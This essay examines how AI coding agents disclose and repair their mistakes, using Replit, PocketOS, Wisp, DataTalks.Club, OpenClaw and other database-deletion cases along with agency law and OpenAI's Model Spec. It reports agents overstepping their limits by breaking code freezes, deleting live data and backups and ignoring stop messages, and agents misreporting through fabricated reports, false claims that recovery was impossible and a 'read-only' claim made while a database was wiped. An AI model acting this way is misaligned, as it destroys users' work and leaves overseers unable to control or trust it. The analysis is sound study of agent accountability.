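According to Drizzle's documentation, the push command compares the structure of the database with the structure defined in the code. That structure includes the tables and columns but not the records in them, so an empty table with the right columns should match.

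So "No changes detected" was not evidence that the records were safe. The command was also not a sensible response to an empty database, because it cannot restore records. If a whole table were missing, a push would recreate it empty.

When the structures differ, a push can drop tables or columns and the data in them, but Drizzle normally warns the developer first. In *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*, a developer reported that Drizzle had asked for confirmation before deleting tables. In *push keeps wanting to truncate my existing table data*, another developer, arush, complained that a push meant to make one change would have recreated the whole database. The code in that post includes a comment warning that a push would "DELETE ALL DATA" in certain tables.

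However, Drizzle also lists a "force" option that accepts all data-loss statements automatically. Prisma, which makes a competing library, warns that such commands "look like a fine way to update a running production database" to an agent. Prisma has a commercial reason to point out a rival's dangers, but its warning also covers its own `prisma db push`.

The command could therefore have emptied Lemkin's tables if the structures differed and the agent either confirmed or forced the deletions. But Drizzle would then have had changes to report, so it is hard to see how one ordinary run could both wipe the database and find nothing to change. The agent may have run the command more than once, deleting the data the first time and finding nothing to change the next. It wrote that it "ran database commands", in the plural, and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit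 Vibe Coding* also mentions "destructive commands". Otherwise, either the project's script did more than push or the tables were already empty.

The published messages are not enough to choose between these explanations. If the tables were already empty, the agent confessed to the wrong act, and whatever removed the records could have done so again after the rollback. The cause therefore matters for practical reasons as well as for fairness to the agent.

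Fast Company's article on its interview with Masad opens with Lemkin telling the agent to freeze the code, then returning to the project to find the records erased. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces this opening. The agent, however, recalled that Lemkin had immediately said "No" and "Stop". Both accounts could be true if he came back just after the command ran, but then he may have seen only the result.

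Despite this doubt, the agent could have firmly admitted that it had run a command during the freeze without permission and that the live tables were empty. Both facts were certain, or a quick check could have confirmed them. The agent could have said, at most, that the command had likely emptied the tables. Lemkin's question, "So you deleted our entire database without permission", combined all three claims, and the agent answered yes.

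A more careful answer might have sounded evasive, especially from an agent that had already written that "something happened". I think the agent could have avoided this by admitting the breach without hedging, because running the command was wrong even if it changed nothing. It could then have expressed doubt only about what emptied the tables.

### Whether demanding an admission does harm

Lemkin's questioning may have made the agent's later work worse. A few days after the deletion, Goedecke argued in *Do not yell at the language model* that users should not force a model to admit its mistakes. On this account, a model adopts a rough persona in order to write plausible text. Training mostly fixes that persona as a cheerful, helpful assistant, but the conversation can shift it. The model's own earlier messages have a lot of influence because it is continuing a text that contains them. If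 it has called the user "bro" once, it will probably do so again. A visible mistake likewise makes another more likely, because the text now features an assistant who makes mistakes, and forcing a long confession adds to the effect.

Goedecke also doubts that confession serves its usual purpose. People who press a colleague to admit a lie hope that the colleague will stop lying, but a model can't simply resolve to stop. Goedecke recommends correcting the model matter-of-factly and moving on, or starting a new conversation if little would be lost. The best option, where the tool allows it, is to go back and reword the message that came before the mistake.

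Goedecke offers no measurements. Developers do use the underlying mechanism when they "prefill" a conversation, writing the model's first reply themselves so that the next one is similar. But that shows an effect on style, and an effect on competence is a larger claim. Anthropic's experiment linking desperation to cheating gives the larger claim some indirect support, but the researchers altered the model's internals directly, and an angry user may not have the same effect.

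Lemkin's project is weak evidence on whether scolding an agent leads to more errors. The false reports of 17 July, the deletion and another broken freeze on 20 July all came after the day-seven confession, but the agent was already inventing people by day four. Users also tend to scold agents that are already failing, so scolding and failure would occur together even if scolding had no effect. A proper test would copy a session just after a mistake, demand an apology in some copies, give a plain correction in the others and compare the number of later errors.

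The advice to go back and reword a message suits a chatbot better than an agent. Rewinding the conversation removes the mistake from the text but doesn't necessarily restore the deleted records. The agent could then carry on with no information about what it had deleted, and the user would lose the agent's account of the commands it ran, an account Lemkin needed.

A user can avoid most of this conflict by copying the action log into a new session and asking what happened. The original session then needs only a short correction. This keeps a grovelling confession out of the agent's working context if Goedecke is right about the effect, and does little harm if not. A brief factual admission is compatible with the argument, because Goedecke's complaint is about berating the model for its mistakes.

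### PocketOS and the law professor's files

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. With a single request to the company's hosting provider, Railway, the agent removed the database and all the backups stored at the same level in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later.

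Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. In the part Mallett quotes, it wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". It said it had decided on its own to delete the storage volume to "fix" a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys a program uses to log in to a service. It also said it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

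This is a better admission than the one Lemkin received. It covers what was done, who did it and which rules were broken, and it gives a cause that someone could investigate, because a credential problem should leave traces in the log. It is less certain that the agent acted for that reason, as with any model's account of its motives. The agent also overstated the effects by calling the deletion the most "irreversible action possible", since the data was later recovered. Crane had made the same mistake, writing that three months of reservations were "gone".

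In its admission, the agent also attributes the whole decision to itself, whereas Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". Both accounts can be right. The agent chose to delete the volume, but its choice does not explain why one request could also delete the backups.

When someone reposted Crane's text on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system, one reader objected that a language model has no "ability to give a confession". Another replied that the agent had listed the rules it violated, and that "confess" was a fair enough word for this. Crane could use the list either way, because each item could be compared with the agent's instructions.

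The third confession is much shorter. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published in November 2026, the agent wrote: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The files later came back through Dropbox.

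The second of those sentences says plainly what the agent did, without talk of catastrophe. But "carelessness" hardly explains the error. Some specific step, perhaps a command that overwrote the originals, turned a renumbering job into a deletion, and Baude would need to know what it was to avoid a repeat. The opening words also show that the agent was replying to an angry user, who probably elicited this admission too.

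These cases are a poor guide to how agents usually admit mistakes. Journalists quote the lines that sound most human, and the rest of each message may have been more useful. An agent that reported deleting three files and said where to find the copies would be unlikely to make the news.

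## When the agent should have told the user

Lemkin got his answers by pressing for them. He had already discovered the loss himself, so even a complete and accurate confession would have come late.

An agent can ask permission before acting, disclose an error unprompted, or answer when questioned. A decorator who needs to move a piano asks the owner first, and if he scratches it, he tells the owner before leaving. If he says nothing until the owner points out the scratch, he has only answered a question, however frankly. Asking gives the owner a chance to prevent the harm and disclosure gives the owner a chance to limit it, while an answer mostly helps to explain it.

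### Four chances to speak

The agent could have spoken to Lemkin before it ran `npm run db:push`. The instructions in replit.md required it to show him every proposed change, so it should have asked him first. By its own account, its queries were already returning nothing, and it should have reported that too, because a user whose application is built around contacts wants to know that they are missing, whatever the cause. If that account is right, the agent had no mistake with the command to admit yet, and one sentence about the empty results would have brought Lemkin in before it changed anything.

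The agent had another chance to tell the user when the command finished. The output would have contained either a list of changes or Drizzle's "No changes detected". If it listed changes, the agent should have reported them immediately, because the database was frozen. If it showed no changes, the agent should still have told the user, though less urgently, because running the command had broken the freeze.

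The agent found the database empty at some point, whether before or after the command. Once it knew that the tables were empty and that it had been running commands on them, it had no good reason not to tell the user.

The agent's last opportunity to tell Lemkin without being asked came when he returned. It told him that something had cleared the data but left out the command it had run. Everything it added later was in answer to a question.

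These moments may have been minutes apart or a night apart. Lemkin's posts are consistent with hours of silence, but by the agent's account he was there almost as soon as the command ran. If so, the agent had hardly any time to disclose anything, and its main failure was that it didn't ask first.

### What people owe those they act for

Under US law, people who act for someone else must keep that person, called the principal, informed. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of this law, describes the duty in section 8.11. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it does not bind them. It says an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's duties, unless the principal has indicated otherwise or doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. This includes facts the agent should know as well as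 those it does know. By that standard, an AI agent with the relevant command in its records could not defend itself by saying it had overlooked the command.

This duty to inform does not depend on fault. An estate agent who hears that a buyer's loan has fallen through must tell the seller, even though the estate agent did nothing wrong. Likewise, Replit's agent did not need to work out who had emptied the tables before reporting that they were empty.

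Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents must also stay within their authority and obey the principal's lawful instructions, and a principal can withdraw authority by giving notice. Lemkin gave notice of the code freeze in replit.md. When an agent has a conflict of interest, the principal's consent counts only if the agent has disclosed the material facts. The same reasoning applies when an agent asks permission to run a risky command. If Replit's agent had asked "May I run db:push?" without saying that the command would act on the live database, a yes from Lemkin would have meant little.

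None of this binds software, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, nevertheless uses agency law to describe the problems AI agents cause, including the gap between what the agent and the principal know. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Because a lawsuit can't make an AI agent more forthcoming, as it can a human agent, developers have to build disclosure into it.

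Lawyers have a more exact rule about their own mistakes. In April 2018 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 481, based on the duty to communicate with clients. Lawyers must disclose material errors to current clients but not former ones, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors*. Minnesota's Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, in *Disclosing errors*, quotes the standard that a lawyer must tell the client when the lawyer believes that "he or she may have materially erred".

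According to Legal News' *ABA issues new guidance on what a lawyer should do*, a lawyer's error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or if it would reasonably lead the client to consider ending the relationship. The second test covers conduct that destroys nothing. The fake reports of 17 July deleted no records, but a client who learned of such reports might well look for another lawyer. Under a similar rule, the agent would have had to disclose them too.

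The opinion is less helpful when a lawyer only suspects a mistake. *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake*, a commentary on JD Supra, concludes that the opinion does not address whether a lawyer who is only concerned about a possible mistake must tell the client, although the words "may have" seem to cover a lawyer who is unsure. On the most charitable reading, the agent was in that position. A lawyer who suspects an error can often spend an afternoon checking the file without making things worse, but the same delay with a live database can add to the damage.

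### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, deals directly with agents that cause damage. It did not apply to Replit's agent, which ran on Anthropic's models.

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a section headed "Control and communicate side effects", which covers side effects such as deleting files and changing documents. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider backing up the current state, and it should document its actions and how to reverse them. Under a separate heading on lying, OpenAI asks the model to be forthright about its actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A model that breaks its instructions "must immediately stop and proactively escalate to a human".

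That last trigger is broader than the lawyers' rule because it does not depend on harm. Breaking the freeze would have met it even if every record had survived. The wording also covers cases where the user is absent, because the human it refers to need not be the user.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The section on side effects is now a user-level principle, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), so a user can explicitly waive it. It was previously a root-level rule, which users could not override.

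Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. It would not have affected Lemkin, who had asked for more communication, but it could matter for a user who tells an agent to get on with the job and stop asking questions. Even then, the waiver has to be explicit, and telling an agent to stop asking permission doesn't tell it to keep quiet about a deleted database.

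### GitLab's deletion in 2017

People also delete production databases, and GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, documented one case unusually well. On 31 January 2017, its engineers were dealing with a surge in database load. At about 23:00 UTC, the surge broke the process that copied the main database to a second server. To restart the copying, an engineer meant to wipe the second server's data directory but ran the command on the main server.

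The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), which puts the deletion at about 23:30. In its first account, GitLab (2017) gave the time as 23:27 and wrote that about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained. The engineers looked for backups and asked for help on Slack. They did not yet know whether they could recover the data.

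GitLab's engineers found no usable regular backup. The best copy was one an engineer had happened to make at 17:20 for unrelated tests. GitLab lost the data users had entered in its database after that, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The site was down for about 18 hours.

In its first public message, GitLab announced "emergency database maintenance" and said the site would go offline. This was accurate but did not tell readers that data had been lost. The company was much franker in a message dated 1 February, quoted in InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017): "We accidentally deleted production data and might have to restore from backup." Here GitLab took responsibility for the deletion and acknowledged that the outcome was uncertain. It also linked to its working notes and later streamed the recovery on YouTube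 to as many as 5,000 viewers at once.

Early disclosure brought colleagues into the search within the first stage of the incident, and taking the site offline prevented users from adding projects that the restoration would have discarded. Disclosure did not bring back the six hours of lost data, because the copy was already that old.

GitLab's engineer had more to fear from speaking up than an AI agent does, but still put their own name in the notes. GitLab later decided to remove names in future cases because other engineers might be less comfortable being named. The comparison is a little unfair to Replit's agent, because the engineer had colleagues on hand and recognised the mistake at once, whereas the agent may have misread what it had done.

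### How sure the agent should be

Finding a cause takes longer than noticing a symptom, so an agent that waits for certainty will often report too late. But if it reports every doubt, the user will soon stop reading its reports. A workable rule is to report on reasonable suspicion when the harm is hard to reverse or when delay leaves the user with fewer remedies. For other errors, the agent can check first and report what it finds.

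Reasonable suspicion here means that the agent has observed something specific that does not fit, and that a real loss is one of the ordinary explanations for it. Finding a table empty that held a thousand records yesterday is enough, but knowing that commands sometimes go wrong is not.

The longer an agent waits to report an error, the more data a rollback discards, because it removes everything written after the checkpoint, the saved state to which it returns. Suppose, with invented figures, that an application gains 60 records an hour and its last checkpoint was at 09:00. At 12:00 an agent empties a table, but the application keeps accepting new records and nobody notices. The user rolls back as soon as the agent reports the problem. If the agent reports it immediately, the rollback discards 180 records, and each hour of delay adds another 60.

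| Agent reports at | Records lost for good | Share due to silence |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 180 | 0 |
| 13:00 | 240 | 60 |
| 18:00 | 540 | 360 |
| 09:00 next day | 1,440 | 1,260 |

In general, the loss is r × (h + d), where r is the number of new records per hour, h is the hours between the checkpoint and the deletion, and d is the hours between the deletion and the agent telling the user. By the time the agent notices the damage, only d can still change. A user can sometimes export the newer records and add them back, but the longer the agent waits, the more records there are to restore. The loss can also jump if the platform keeps checkpoints for a limited time and the last good one expires.

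In the same example, the agent should report even a small suspicion of harm. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, D the loss from waiting if it is, and I the loss from interrupting the user. Reporting now is worthwhile when p × D is greater than I. If retyping a record takes a minute, an hour's delay loses 60 minutes. If reading a false alarm takes two minutes, the agent should report once p exceeds 2/60, or about 3 per cent. For a misspelt heading, D is close to zero for the first hour, so the agent can fix it and mention it later.

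Lemkin's application was a demo, so if the agent had waited an hour to tell him, he would probably have lost few new records. He could also have lost whatever he built in that hour, because a rollback would undo that too.

An agent can report a possible error early if it doesn't claim more certainty than it has. It needs little evidence to write "the table looks empty and I am checking", but a great deal to write "recovery is impossible". Early reports will more often be wrong, and Lemkin nearly lost his data because of a wrong report, but the trouble with that report was its certainty. Replit's agent declared the data lost too quickly, after being slow to raise the alarm about its command.

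### Hard cases

Users are often away when an agent makes a mistake, since much of an agent's appeal is that it can work unattended. If the user is away, the agent should stop making changes and send the alert by whatever route is most likely to reach a person, such as an e-mail or a phone notification. If it has only the chat window, it should put the alert ahead of any progress report so that the user sees it first.

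Sending an alert is not enough if nobody receives it. GitLab's backups had been failing before the deletion, and the system was set up to e-mail the staff about errors. The receiving mail server rejected those e-mails because they lacked the required authentication, so the staff did not find out until they needed a backup. An agent that gets no reply should try another way to reach the user if it has one.

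An agent that loses a database should also tell the user before it tries to recover the data. If it attempts the repair first so that it can report a solved problem, the user will learn of the loss only after the agent has made more changes to the database, and the repair might fail. Fixing the error before reporting it is fine for something like a typo.

The decision is easier when the agent is unsure whether it caused the loss. It should report the loss and list its own recent commands on that database, without waiting to find out whether any of them caused it. Similarly, a house-sitter who finds the kitchen flooded calls the owner and mentions having used the washing machine before working out whether it was to blame. Replit's agent reported the loss but didn't mention the commands it had run.

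A long session may produce dozens of small errors, and a full list could hide the one that matters. In its 2025 text, OpenAI partly addresses this by asking for the key points first and a detailed audit trail on request. It also warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial steps can train them to approve everything automatically. Frequent disclosures can have the same effect. The agent should therefore report a serious error in a separate message and collect the small ones in a summary at the end of the task.

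An agent may play down its own errors when it judges how serious they are. The lawyers' standard helps because it relies on an outsider's judgement. The agent can ask whether an engineer with no stake in the work would expect the error to harm the user or make the user reconsider relying on the agent. By that standard, if a software test failed and the agent then fixed the problem, it should mention this in its summary. If the agent reported a failed test as a pass, it should tell the user in a separate message, even if the program now works.

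### Two agents that announced their own deletions

In July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's website and appears to have then reported it without being asked. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) retold it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab.

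The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the tool the address of the live database instead, so it reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and almost 130 entries about the products the site covered.

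A few minutes later, after a series of routine progress reports, the agent warned that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed, that it was at fault and that it had to say so immediately. Antipov mentions no question from the developer in between, which suggests that the agent disclosed the error without being asked, though the evidence is one person's account, retold in translation.

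The agent's messages were good in both content and order. It raised the alarm when it suspected a loss and confirmed the loss after checking. It had wide permission to act, so its main error was choosing the wrong database, whereas Replit's agent had also broken an explicit freeze. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild parts of the site.

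The September 2026 case is less clear. An agent repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a Windows pointer that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent treated junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions, so badly that the file history could not be recovered.

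TechRadar's headline (Fadilpašić, 2026) begins *'I broke something'* and adds that the agent then apologised. This sounds like an announcement, but it could equally be a reply to a developer asking where the files had gone. SC Media UK describes the deletion but not the conversation. The July case therefore counts as an unprompted disclosure, and the September case only as a possible one.

### The message Lemkin needed

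Lemkin did not need a full acknowledgment in the first minute. He needed to hear that something was wrong, what the agent had done and what he should avoid doing. The details could follow once someone had read the log. If the agent had stopped at the empty queries, it could have left out the two sentences about the command. Having run it, the agent should have written at once:

> The contacts tables in the live database are returning no records. I just ran `npm run db:push` on that database, during the freeze and without asking you. I don't know yet whether that emptied them. Please don't add or edit anything for now, because a rollback could discard your changes. I have stopped and will change nothing else until you reply.

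## What repairing the damage required of the agent

Repair means limiting and undoing the damage, finding its cause and making a repeat less likely. An agent can acknowledge or disclose an error by writing a few true sentences, but to repair one it usually needs backups kept by someone else and the user's permission. Nobody credits Replit's agent with helping to recover Lemkin's contacts, and it had told him that recovery was impossible.

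### Repair during a freeze

The steps need to come in a certain order, because a hasty restoration can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

| Step | What it required of Replit's agent |
|---|---|
| Stop | Run nothing more that changes code or data, including attempts to fix the tables |
| Keep the evidence | Give Lemkin the commands it had run and their output |
| Find out what can be recovered | Look up the rollback feature, or tell him that it could not |
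| Put the options to the user | Describe a rollback and what Lemkin would lose by it |
| Act only with permission | Leave the rollback to Lemkin, or wait for a clear yes |
| Verify the result | Count the restored contacts and compare the total with an earlier one |
| Find the cause | Work out which command emptied the tables, and when |
| Prevent a repeat | Get something changed that would block the same command next time |

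The freeze still applied during the repair, even though the agent had already broken it. A rollback is a bigger change than the command that deleted the data, since it replaces the code as well as the data. The agent could recommend a rollback but not start one. It could still count rows and read the documentation, because neither changes anything.

The exception to asking first is when damage is still spreading. GitLab's engineer was right to cancel the 2017 deletion at once and ask for help afterwards. But the damage to Lemkin's database had stopped spreading by the time he was questioning the agent. The records were gone, and the platform's saved history would last for days, so waiting for his answer would have done very little harm.

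Keeping the evidence was more awkward, because writing a log file into a frozen project is itself a change. The agent could have pasted the commands into the chat and asked Lemkin to copy them outside Replit, since a rollback would also remove the chat.

### How Replit's rollback worked

Lemkin could roll back the database with App History, the "time travel" feature that Replit had launched in May 2025, two months before the agent called recovery impossible. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how the feature works on the blog of Neon, which supplies the databases behind Replit's apps. Replit could already return an app's code to an earlier checkpoint, and App History made each checkpoint record the state of the database as well.

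Neon keeps a history of the changes to a database, typically for up to seven days. It can use that history to create a branch, a second database that holds the data as it stood at a chosen time. The branch shares its stored data with the original until one of them changes, so Neon can create it almost instantly.

When a user previews a checkpoint from, say, three days ago, Replit gets a branch of the database as it was then from Neon, connects it to a temporary server and loads the matching version of the code. The user can then click around in the old app without affecting the live one. If the user rolls back, the branch replaces the current database. Lemkin could therefore have tested the agent's claim at no risk. Masad called the feature "a one-click restore" in a post that The Stack quotes.

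The agent's false claim that rollback did not cover databases is easier to understand because it had been true of Replit until that spring. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the same month as App History, so their training data is very unlikely to have described it.

A rollback also resets the agent. Soto writes that it returns to "what it knew at that point in time", and Replit's documentation in July 2025 listed the conversation among the things a rollback discards. If Lemkin's rollback worked as documented, the restored agent had no record of having deleted anything, and its account of the deletion survived only in his screenshots and whatever logs Replit kept.

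The seven-day limit made the false claim dangerous. Lemkin reported the loss on 18 July, so the history needed to undo it would have expired around 25 July. If he had believed the agent and spent a week collecting the contacts again by hand, the only good copy could have expired while he worked. *Lost of database records*, an undated thread on Replit's forum, describes a case in which the history came close to expiring. The user lost every record on a Sunday evening and tried to restore them from the seven-day history, but got an error. By Friday, which the user took to be the last day support would be working before the history expired, the data was still missing. Lemkin also had only seven days, though the false report delayed him by only about one.

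Replit has since changed how recovery works. According to its current documentation, a checkpoint rollback never touches the production database. Users restore that database separately, to any second within a window of seven days by default, and they can first browse the old tables in a read-only view. After a restore, they can restore again to an earlier point but not a later one, and lengthening the window does not recover expired history. An agent that told a user today that checkpoint rollback does not cover the production database would be right, but it would be wrong to call the data lost.

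The last step in Replit's guide to checkpoints is to check that the files, database and agent context match the chosen state. Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, but nobody has published a count of the contacts before and after.

### An experiment with database mistakes

Replit's apps store their data in PostgreSQL, a widely used database engine (the program that stores and retrieves records). Lemkin was able to recover his data because of the history that Neon keeps underneath PostgreSQL. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested how much can be recovered without such a history.

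They built a fictional shop with live and test data and marked every fiftieth live record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent only if protected records were still missing or altered after they had tried the engine's own recovery methods.

In the first part, the researchers used no AI. They ran 22 scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, on four database engines. On PostgreSQL, 21 of the mistakes applied and 17 caused permanent data loss. MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite did about as badly. The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each engine's makers recommend, and recovered every protected record on all four.

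The score was perfect partly because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake and added no new records in between. The result confirms that the recommended procedures work, but a business that restored last night's backup would lose any orders placed since. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup also failed to remove a new administrator account that one scripted mistake had created. An agent that checked only the customer records would have missed the account.

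In the second part, agents running on six small open models worked through 9,468 trials on nine engines. Many tasks contained a trap. In one, the user declared a code freeze and asked only for the number of cancelled orders. In another, the agent had to free space on a nearly full disk. The table shows the results for five engines in their default setup, with the four models that did most of the trials.

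| Engine | Trials that lost protected records | Trials where the loss survived recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| ClickHouse | 68 of 432 | 17 of 431 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 of 432 | 59 of 432 |
| MySQL | 66 of 432 | 66 of 432 |
| SQLite | 67 of 432 | 67 of 432 |

Cassandra did best because by default it saves a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The researchers attempted recovery within seconds, which is the best case. An agent that first mentioned a dropped ClickHouse table in its summary ten minutes later would have reported it too late for the easy remedy.

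Across all nine engines, 392 trials in the default setup ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Some agents had instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the copy was not on it. Others dropped the copy to save space. The original orders survived in those trials, but the shop lost the backup it would need to recover from a later accident. The agent at PocketOS likewise deleted backups that were stored beside the live data.

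The agents were also unreliable at reporting what needed repairing. After damaging data, they left no usable account of it in at least a fifth of trials, mostly because they ran out of turns before writing a report. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise comparing the database before and after, instead of relying on the agent to list what it changed.

All of these results come from small models, and the much stronger models in commercial products may make fewer mistakes or report them better. The recovery results should carry over more easily, because they depend mainly on the database engine and its settings. The researchers make a database tool, but they preregistered their design and published their trial records.

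### Tracing the command

Finding the cause may have to begin before the restoration, because the damaged database holds some of the evidence. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026 by the blogging software company Wisp, shows how much evidence a wiped database can hold. After a user logged in and got a brand-new account, Wisp's team found the company's live PostgreSQL database empty.

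A table can end up empty because a command deleted its rows or because one command dropped the table and another recreated it. The two look the same to a user but leave different traces. PostgreSQL keeps an estimate of the number of rows in each table and sets it to -1 for a new table it has not yet measured. If someone deletes the rows, the old estimate remains for a while. PostgreSQL also counts the rows deleted from each table.

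Wisp's important tables all had an estimate of -1 and almost no recorded deletions, a sign that the tables were new. This evidence is a little weaker than Wisp suggests, because PostgreSQL's `TRUNCATE` command empties a table without counting each row as deleted. Two other clues settled the matter. The table where Prisma records its past changes was gone, and a group of tables that Prisma did not manage was untouched. Some Prisma command had evidently rebuilt everything Prisma managed.

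The team then searched nearly 2,000 session transcripts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved on a developer's machine, and found the command in one of them. The agent had used Prisma to compare versions of the database and had specified the live database as the shadow database, the same error as in the July 2026 case of the developer's website. It ran the command at 14:32:39, and the first new user account in the empty database was created 72 seconds later.

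Just before running it, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that the live database was "completely healthy". If Wisp had simply asked whether it had changed anything, the agent would probably have said no.

An agent can still do much of the tracing by querying the database's statistics, searching thousands of transcripts and matching the times. This needs no memory of the accident, so a fresh session would do as well as the original. The agent should use a read-only connection, because the agent at Wisp wiped the database when it thought it was only inspecting it.

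The same queries might have settled whether `npm run db:push` deleted the data in Lemkin's database. Freshly created tables would have been consistent with that command, while thousands of recorded deletions would have pointed to a different one. Someone had to run the queries before the rollback, because the restored branch replaced the damaged database. Neither Lemkin nor Replit has said whether anyone did.

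### Copies out of reach, and no copy at all

In February 2026 an agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is a post-mortem by Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases to match a written plan. Terraform tracks what it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without it, Terraform began building duplicates of everything.

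Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over the old Terraform folder, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove them, and Grigorev let it run. The state file now listed the real system, so the command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic snapshots.

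Grigorev looked for a snapshot in his Amazon Web Services account and found none. An agent in his position could have concluded in good faith that the data was gone. But Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. An agent that finds no backup should report that it can see none and suggest asking the provider at once. Kaya and colleagues point out that a layer beyond the agent's reach saved the data in the Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases.

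The agent could contribute little to this repair except accurate information. When Grigorev asked where the database was, it told him plainly that it had been deleted. Getting the data back took a phone call of up to an hour, an upgrade to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his cloud costs, and a day offline. He then counted 1,943,200 rows in one table and saw that the homework was there. He gives no earlier count for comparison, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. He has since automated a better test, which restores the latest backup into a new database every night and runs a query on it.

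Sometimes no copy of the lost work exists. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also blames an agent, but notes that the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor".

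*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that a person had made the mistake and no AI was involved. TV4 is not neutral, but no one else has described an investigation, so the case should not count as an AI accident without better evidence. Anyone who believed the first story, that AI had deleted the series, might have banned agents from the server without fixing the backup, whose failure made the loss permanent.

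The raw footage survived, so the producers are cutting the season again for release in 2027. Repair in such a case means redoing the work. An agent that had caused the loss would have to tell the user clearly what was gone and leave the raw material alone. It could also offer to do some of the work itself. Lemkin faced a smaller version of this problem, because the rollback discarded whatever he and the agent had built since the checkpoint. The agent could presumably have rebuilt much of it, but its conversation had also been reset, so Lemkin would have had to describe what was missing.

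### What a promise not to repeat is worth

A person's promise not to repeat a mistake has some value because the person will remember it and stands to lose something by breaking it. Unless its developer retrains it, a language model starts the next session unchanged, with only the files or notes that the surrounding software supplies. Its promise is therefore worth no more than whatever change is made to prevent the mistake.

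In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that its size had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older text to make room for new, and that her instruction was lost as a result.

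After the agent began deleting, Yue sent it several messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., including "Stop don't do anything", but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program herself. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A built-in command is a better way to stop the agent than a chat message because it does not depend on the model giving the message its proper weight.

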